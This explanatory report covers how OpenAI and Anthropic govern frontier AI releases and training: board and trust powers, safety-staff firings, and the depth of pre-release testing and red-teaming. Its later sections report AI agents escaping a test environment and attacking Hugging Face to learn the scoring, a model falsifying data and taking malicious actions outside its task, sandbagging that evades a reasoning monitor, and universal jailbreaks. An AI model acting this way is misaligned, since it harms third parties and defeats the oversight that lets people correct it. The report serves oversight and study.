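In Fortune (2024), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. This is one person's account, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

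The most serious case came in October 2026, after OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate it independently. On 8 October the three published a four-page letter arguing that such abrupt dismissals made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models closely and to keep its commitment to embed outside safety auditors in the company. They also denied leaking concerns to the press about the monitoring of Astra.

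CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported OpenAI's reply that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) adds that OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns. The company did not publish the details. Wang said OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email, using access that the company had given her for recruiting and that she had asked its IT staff to remove. Korbak, who wrote that talking to METR was his job, said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR.

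The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI was punishing dissent. Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be true, if OpenAI considered some of what he told METR a misuse of confidential information. That possibility exposes a gap in the protections at both companies. A researcher who works with outside auditors has to judge what to tell them, and the company can later decide that the judgement was wrong. Limits on non-disparagement terms like Anthropic's wouldn't help, because the alleged offence is disclosing information, not criticising the company. The three addressed their letter to the SSC, the SAG and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny. The SAG is a poor place to appeal against management, since management appoints its members.

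Management also controls the teams that prepare the SAG's evidence. OpenAI set up the SAG and a dedicated Preparedness team under the same document in 2023, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, an AI policy database. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this, saying that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (both accounts are relayed in Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Both sides agree that senior staff in separate areas now hold the responsibility. This may work well, but it gives Jain's judgement more weight, because fewer people below her see all the risks together. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first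 in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that several experienced people had also left by then, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

A good argument for leaving the decision with executives anyway is that only they can fix what the reviewers find. A committee can declare monitoring inadequate, but it can't reassign engineers or give up computing power that a product team wants. If it had a veto but no budget, it might block models without making any of them safer. OpenAI's framework accordingly makes the chief executive, or a designated person, responsible for both the release decision and funding the safeguards.

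OpenAI's management used this power in the summer of 2026. In July it paused internal access to a long-running model after finding failures that earlier tests had missed, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026). In August it paused RL on its newest models and kept many of Astra's workloads on hold until they could run in more secure environments. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, and wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development because of safety concerns.

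These decisions show that executives will sometimes make large sacrifices for safety. But the July pause followed failures that staff had already seen, and the August pause followed the Hugging Face incident, although OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to that incident. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that Astra was Critical, which made its own rule about halting development relevant. A harder test would be an objection based only on a forecast, before anything had gone wrong and while a competitor was about to release a similar model. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause, but Axios cautioned that market pressure would affect how long such efforts last.

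The argument about resources also doesn't justify all the power executives now have. It explains why they should choose how to fix a problem, but someone else could decide whether the problem is serious enough to stop for. OpenAI already separates the two decisions when it monitors training and testing. The most serious kind of alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, and if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives staff at that level comparable power over the release of a model.

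## Can a board or trust stop a release or a training run?

The executives who approve models answer to a board of directors, and at Anthropic a trust can choose most of the board. Such a body may hold any of four powers. If it has a right to information, management must tell it about a decision, though perhaps only afterwards. If it has a power of approval, management can't go ahead until it agrees, so it can delay a release by not answering. If it has a veto, the release goes ahead unless it objects, so the veto is nearly useless to directors who learn about a model too late. It may also have the power to replace the managers, though this is a drastic way to stop one model.

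OpenAI and Anthropic divide these powers differently:

| Body | Information | Approval | Veto | Replacing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | The chair receives what the company's board receives | An "effective approval right" on safety, in an unpublished contract | Can halt releases | None |
| Board of the OpenAI Foundation | Through the SSC and directors who sit on both boards | Changes to the company's mission, or its sale | Through the SSC | Appoints and removes the company's directors |
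| Anthropic's board | Risk Reports, after executives have approved them | Changes to the scaling policy; Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | No specific veto, only its general authority over management | Can dismiss the chief executive |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Risk Reports and regular briefings | Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk; the choice of outside reviewers | None over releases in the scaling policy | Elects and removes four of seven directors, with a limit on one |

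### When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled all of OpenAI. On 17 November it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

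An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the firing. The two are hard to separate because the board relied on Altman for information about the company's safety work. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Natasha McCauley, who also voted to remove him, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra, and described resistance to oversight and repeated crises.

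In the most specific allegation, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a governance expert paid by Musk's side, testified that if this was true, a board could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But Musk's case was that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders, so the verdict doesn't establish whether the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo was true.

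In 2023, OpenAI's directors had full legal authority to fire Altman, but that wasn't enough to keep him out, because much of the company's value lay in employees who were threatening to leave if he didn't return. A board that delays a model for a month asks far less of staff and investors than one that fires a popular chief executive, but OpenAI had no board committee responsible for such delays at the time.

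### What OpenAI's safety committee can order

The SSC, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, could delay a release from the start. It gained firmer legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and held a 26% stake. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments from OpenAI.

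The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contain nearly the same terms. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) stays within the nonprofit. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. On these subjects, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's board can remove directors who fail to do so.

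OpenAI can't rewrite these terms as easily as it can its Preparedness Framework. The California agreement ends only if both sides consent, and a court in San Francisco would settle any dispute over it. The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority. It must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its exclusive right to appoint the company's directors. But these terms require only notice, not permission, and the nonprofit's board may still choose to give up the special shares that give it control.

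The SSC's power over a training run is much less certain than its power over a release. It oversees "model development and deployment", but a release is the only thing the agreements explicitly say it can halt. A pause in training could count as a safety measure, and the approval right might cover the start of a run. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that creates this right or explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. Not For Private Gain (2026), an audit by lawyers from two advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring, asks the company to disclose both and notes that the Preparedness Framework still doesn't mention the committee's power to halt a release.

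The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that it had "formally requested a delay of models" on two occasions (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He said it had asked for more data before its final review many other times, which also caused delays, and that management had not pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than receive presentations. It doesn't show what would happen if Altman refused such a request, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

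### How much Anthropic's trust controls

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors may weigh profit against safety, while OpenAI's may not. Stokel-Walker describes a duty to balance the interests of shareholders and of people affected by the company's work with its public mission. The LTBT influences how the board does this by choosing board members.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, although Anthropic's founders helped choose the first group. In October 2026 there were four trustees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report that relays TechCrunch. They were Neil Shah, a global health expert who chairs the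 trust; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

The trust can fill four of the board's seven seats. Its appointees became a majority on 14 April 2026, according to Kingston, a business ethics professor, but lost that majority in May when one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned. The trust had not replaced him by late October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, found that the charter in force in early October let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. For about five months, he could therefore have won a vote against all three of the trust's directors if the other two shareholder-chosen directors, one of them his sister Daniela, supported him. He would have lost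 the casting vote on any matter where he had a conflict of interest, presumably including his own dismissal. The trust could have regained its majority at any time by filling its empty seat.

Neither the board nor the trust has a general right to approve models. The chief executive and the RSO make those decisions and report them afterwards. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Because the board directs the company, it could presumably order management to stop a release or training run, but it would have to act on its own initiative.

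The exception applies when Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and an argument based on marginal risk plays "a major role" in its decision to go ahead. The board and the LTBT must then both approve the Risk Report, so either can block it. Even when the argument plays a smaller role in justifying the decision, the report must compare Anthropic's models and protections with its competitors', explain how much the comparison mattered, describe any benefits of going ahead, and list what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

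It makes sense to require more approval for this argument than for others, because any company can use other companies' behavior to excuse its own. But Anthropic doesn't define a "major role", so the RSO, who is one of the two people asking for approval, would decide what counts. The executives could also avoid the vote by relying on other arguments. Because Risk Reports cover models that are already in use, the board and trust might refuse approval only after a model's release. A refusal could affect later training plans, but the policy doesn't say whether Anthropic would have to withdraw the model.

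The trust has other ways to intervene. It can demand an outside review of any Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says the trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report and should do so next time. Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which gives the trust a chance to object through its directors. The trust may also have stronger rights. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says it can block important decisions, but under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed.

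### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The listing gave the company's seven founders lasting control over shareholder votes. They belong to Founder LLC, which holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes (Wise, *Anthropic IPO Live*, 2026). Public investors get one vote per share and even together can't outvote the founders. If the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, their votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

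The founders can now elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Before the listing, common shareholders elected two of them and outside investors with preferred shares elected the third. The trust keeps its four seats, but if it nominates someone for one "designated" seat, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can now reject the decision and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

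The trust could lose its majority because of that limit. If the trust tried to remove a designated director who sided with the founders, and the employees voted to keep that director, the founders would have four of the seven votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, although he expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

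In 2023, OpenAI's employees defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees now have a formal vote on one board seat that might decide the majority. They may well use it to protect safety, since many joined because of the company's mission. But a long delay to an important model could lower the value of any shares they own, and a chief executive who opposed the delay would be seeking votes from people he had hired.

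The founders' control also benefits safety, because outside investors who want faster releases can't take over the board. The company's legal form helps protect directors from shareholder lawsuits when they put safety ahead of profit. But the founders include the chief executive and the president, so their control also protects management from directors who want it to slow down. The listing therefore made it easier for Anthropic's leaders to stop a release or a training run themselves, but probably harder for anyone else to make them do so.

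### Google, Meta and xAI

At the other large American developers, a parent company or a founder has the power to stop a model. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, as the Wall Street Journal reported at the time. Alphabet can therefore stop DeepMind from releasing a model or overrule a DeepMind decision to hold one back.

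Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes. A director who objected to a release could argue with him but would need his votes to stay on the board. SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, acquired xAI in 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

Anthropic's new shares have something in common with these arrangements, as *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) suggests in its title. The important difference is that Anthropic's founders choose only three of seven directors. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX don't appear to have a body like the LTBT or the SSC, with a public duty to put safety first and members whom the founder can't replace. At those three companies, a founder worried about a model could stop it immediately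 without persuading anyone, but the other directors could do little if the founder wasn't worried.

### Do these powers matter if nobody uses them?

There is no public record of a board or trust at any of these companies stopping a release or a training run against management's wishes. OpenAI's directors acted against management in 2023, but not to stop a particular model. The SSC delayed two models, but according to Kolter, management accepted the delays. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it presented the decision as the company's own, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

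The lack of open conflict could mean that the powers work. An executive who expects the SSC to reject a weak safety case has a reason to improve it or postpone the release without being asked, and outsiders would then see no vetoes. Kolter testified that the committee's questions alone had delayed several models, which fits this explanation. The agreements with the attorneys general should strengthen the effect. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that he expected the committee to have a "pretty active role".

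But outsiders would also see no vetoes if the directors were too busy or too poorly informed to use them. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, by Kolter's count, but they work for the company the committee is supposed to check. Kolter has a valuable right to the information the company's board receives, but it doesn't help if management tells neither board about a problem. McCauley has said that in 2023, too, the nonprofit's board depended on the company's leaders to keep it informed.

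The Hugging Face incident shows how this can happen. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI resumed such tests three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures, though OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation. If OpenAI's own specialists didn't recognise the danger, a committee of part-time directors probably wouldn't have either, even with a complete briefing.

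The nonprofit board's independence is also in doubt. Most of its directors also sit on the company's board, and two who joined both boards in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has taken some steps to address this. Kolter has never sat on the company's board, and in September 2026 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, who attends the company board's meetings only as a non-voting observer. The attorneys general had set an October deadline for appointing a second director outside the company's board, and his appointment came before it.

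Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, so they are more independent than most of OpenAI's directors, but they have less direct authority over models. Mowshowitz describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Outside reviewers could supply the technical knowledge that trustees lack, so it is disappointing that the trust didn't ask for any reviewers in August. The trust's main power is choosing directors, and it left one of its four board seats empty for months. It may have had good reasons, such as a difficult search, but an executive would have had little reason to fear a trust that wasn't using its full share of votes.

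Deterrence is therefore most plausible for releases at OpenAI. A release is planned and reviewed in advance, the committee has delayed models before, and management knows it could do so again. Training involves hundreds of smaller decisions, such as whether to restart a test after a server crash, and staff make most of them long before a director could intervene. A board can affect those decisions only if it sets rules in advance or has its own people watching the work, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not shown that their boards do either.

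## How much testing is done before a decision, and what can it show?

Executives and directors rarely test a model themselves. They rely on what testers found before the deadline, so the quality of a decision depends partly on the testers' resources. A red-teaming budget consists of calendar time, people, computing power and money, and a company that reports only one of these can give a misleading impression. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* describes a six-month project in 2023 on biological dangers. The company spent a little more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts during the project, which is about four weeks of full-time work for one person.

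Companies publish only parts of these budgets. The table draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, and *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for finding faults). "Not given" means these sources give no figure.

| Exercise | Calendar time | People | Computing power | Money |
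|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests of Astra, 2026 | 27 days from the provisional Critical rating to release; total not given | Four private firms for jailbreaks, plus other outside testers; staff numbers not given | About 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the automated red-teaming; total not given | Not given |
| Anthropic's bug bounties on its biological weapons filters, 2026 | 20 April to 11 September | Not given | Not given | Not given |
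| Anthropic's automated red-teaming of the same filters, 2026 | 24 to 48 hours | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge, 2025 | 3 to 10 February | 339 participants | Not given | $55,000 in prizes |

A GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip, and OpenAI states its figure in terms of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, or at least 54 million GPU-hours. OpenAI's measured red-teaming of Astra used less than half a percent of that. The measurement includes the computing Astra used to respond to attacks but leaves out the models that wrote them. Astra presumably took far more computing to train than GPT-4 did, though, so red-teaming probably still used little computing compared with training.

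### From six months to a few days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It spent more than six months of that time testing the model and making it safer, with help from over 50 outside experts.

Testers had about a week to evaluate GPT-4o before its release in May 2024, according to The Washington Post. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Wall Street Journal later reported that safety staff had nine days, worked up to 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. Its sources also said that an analysis after the release had found the model too persuasive for OpenAI's internal standards. OpenAI published its system card in August, three months after the release. The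 card rated persuasion as a medium risk, which was low enough for release under OpenAI's framework, and gave the evidence for that rating.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to test o3, a model trained to reason at length. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of that model's dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and that it balanced speed with thoroughness. METR also tested o3 before release and said it had done so in a relatively short time.

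These reports probably exaggerate the decline, because they measure different things. GPT-4's six months included work to improve the model, while the o3 figure is the time some testers had. OpenAI also released models more often by 2025, so testers could reuse methods from the previous model. But automation can't fully replace time when nobody knows yet what to look for, as with the GPT-4 abilities that took two months to find.

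Rushed testing can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and that some of its tests had lacked basic methods for getting a model to show its full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic thought the effect on its results was small. It extended the permitted interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid "lower-quality, rushed" work. That gave testers more time for each round but also allowed a model to improve for longer between rounds.

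### The computing power OpenAI promised

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new Superalignment team that would research how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The promise covered research rather than pre-release testing, but both need chips that product teams also want.

Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had been struggling to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%.

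The promise was hard to check from the start because OpenAI did not explain whether the team would receive a fifth of its 2023 chips every year or a smaller share that added up to a fifth over four years. In July 2024 Sam Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety work across the whole company, which could include much more than the original research. For instance, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring tool use when customers run Astra, at "significant compute cost". This might count as safety work, although it adds nothing to testing before release. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published accounts showing whether it kept either version of the promise.

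### What outside testers received in 2026

Some outside testers of Astra had little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days, and for two of them it had fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied how easily people could monitor Astra. It reported that limited time reduced the depth of its analysis, and it could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent.

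A few hours can be enough to find a serious fault, though. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. A universal jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards that works on many different requests without being redesigned. This one worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. The red-teaming took about six hours, according to Digital Today. Short tests are therefore much better at showing that a safeguard fails than that it works.

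Testers also need the right kind of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received a version of Astra without the usual refusals, so it could measure the model's knowledge without refusals hiding it. The four private firms could see which layer of protection had blocked each attack. Apollo had never been able to read the reasoning of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had to use the older GPT-5.5 for part of its comparison. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes another useful kind of access, OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" before the release of GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

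Outsiders may also think of tests that the company didn't. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target outside the assigned task to see whether the model would cheat by attacking it, which it never did. UK AISI built a different test, in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts at the task had failed. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to add harmful code to other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The whole environment was simulated, and UK AISI could not tell how much of Astra's behavior was due to suspecting this. Still, OpenAI's result of zero did not extend to a similar test designed by someone else.

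UK AISI then began to lose access. Anthropic did not let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first such exclusion. The British government responded to the report by saying that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic. Later in September, there were reports that the institute would not receive new models from OpenAI or Anthropic (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

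*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in 2025 government researchers received Anthropic's systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and that Anthropic changed its defences because of what they found. UK AISI can still test a model after release, but by then customers are already using it.

Anthropic may have had a safety reason for excluding UK AISI. Weeks earlier, according to Ticong, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of them. In one case, an agent wrote harmful code for a real open-source project and invented identities to try to get the person in charge to accept it. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off Anthropic's cyber safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged failures in both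 security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some outside cyber tests. OpenAI had also decided in August to recommend security controls to its testing partners for risky work. But Anthropic has not publicly given these incidents as its reason for the exclusion, and better containment would address the problem without ending the tests.

### Automated attacks against bounty hunters

A short testing schedule matters less if companies can automate red-teaming. Anthropic had promised to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal red team that would outperform its bug bounties. On 19 October 2026, it announced that it had done this with an automated system.

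Anthropic compared the system with the bounties it had run that year on its biological weapons classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. It paired each of eight questions from the bounties with each of three generations of the filters, making 24 pairs. The system's result beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied it in one. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

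This is strong evidence that automated attacks can be much faster than a public bounty, but weaker evidence that they are better. Anthropic judged the results itself and has not explained how it decided that one attack beat another, although it plans to publish a fuller account. The 24 pairs also overlap, since an attack that works on one generation of filters may well work on the next. And a bounty hunter has little reason to improve an attack that has already won the prize, so the best submission may not be the best people could do.

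It also isn't clear whether the two sides had the same information. OpenAI's automated attackers can often read Astra's private reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards, a large advantage over outsiders. If Anthropic's system had similar help, the comparison shows that the company can find its own weaknesses quickly, but not that an outsider with the same software could.

Fast testing is most useful if the company has time to act on the results. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier bounty that opened for applications in mid-May 2025 and ran until 18 May. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to use the new safeguards, four days after the bounty ended. Even on that schedule, an automated search that takes two days would leave time to repair a filter and attack it again.

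### Astra's 91.5% refusal rate

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, published two days later, gives 95% confidence intervals of 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol. Intervals this wide imply a test of a few hundred prompts. The two intervals are too far apart for luck to explain the difference.

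The choice of prompts can explain part of the improvement. OpenAI used a fixed set that attacker models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Attacks that worked on older models will tend to make a new one look good, and OpenAI warns that the older models' low scores were to be expected. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise particular attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used in training. This makes the improvement more credible, but these prompts were still written to jailbreak Astra's predecessors.

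OpenAI also ran the test on the model alone, without the filters that protect the product, so the result doesn't show that 8.5% of such attacks would succeed against ChatGPT. But the test was too easy in one respect, because a fixed prompt can't change in response to a refusal. OpenAI therefore ran a separate test with attackers that could adjust their approach over several messages. When attackers had n attempts, Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. It again did better than earlier models, and this result is more relevant to a determined attacker than the headline figure.

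OpenAI relied partly on the four private firms to test the complete system. They found no jailbreak that both got past OpenAI's policies and left the model capable enough to be dangerous. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and the company added protections against them. The firms' results were therefore weak evidence that no serious jailbreak existed.

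### What 1,000 failed attacks can show

Suppose testers attack a safeguard 1,000 times and fail every time. If each attack has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

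The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 1,000 failed attacks, the limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, someone who tried 10,000 times would succeed about 30 times. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the testers would need about three million failed attacks with no successes.

Apollo's work on Astra shows how a smaller test can miss rare behavior. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have about an 18% chance of finding no falsification. Apollo also did 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. The true rate under those conditions could still be as high as 0.015%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

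For attacks by people, even the 0.3% limit is too optimistic. The formula assumes that each attempt is independent and that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. But 1,000 rewordings of one trick provide little more information than a single attempt, and real attackers learn from their failures and look for attacks the testers didn't think of.

In Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025, for example, participants held more than 300,000 chats with a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most presumably failed to break the protections. If Anthropic had looked only at the first 1,000 chats, it might well have found no successes and calculated an upper limit of 0.3% on the success rate. But within eight days four teams had earned prizes, some of them for universal or nearly universal jailbreaks. Other people can copy such a jailbreak, and their success rate may be close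 to 100% until the company fixes the fault.

It is more useful to measure how much time, skill and money an attacker needs to find the first jailbreak that works. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks will probably always exist, and aims to make them take "considerable time and effort" to discover. The six hours that UK AISI spent on GPT-5.5 is one such measurement. But these estimates can quickly go out of date if automated attackers can do in two days what used to take people months.

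Real attackers usually can't see which filter stopped them, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that keep trying. So a safeguard that resists well-informed testers may hold up better against ordinary criminals than the test suggests. But attackers can open new accounts and share what they learn. They can also keep trying for as long as the model is on sale, while Astra's testers had weeks at most after the model's provisional Critical rating.

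A model can also adapt when its own intentions are being tested. Apollo found that in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, and 50.6% at the highest, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere. OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI did not find Astra doing this without instructions, but concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it did. Repeating a test thousands of times would give a more precise estimate of how Astra behaves when it suspects a test, but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about how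 it behaves at other times.

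## How are large training runs and internal use governed?

Astra's testers examined a model that OpenAI was about to release, but the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The research model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A rule that applies only before a public release would not have covered it.

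The break-in happened during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards so that the test would show their full skill. The agents left the test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked. After further tests, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time, which it had not used in the internal test, would have prevented the incident.

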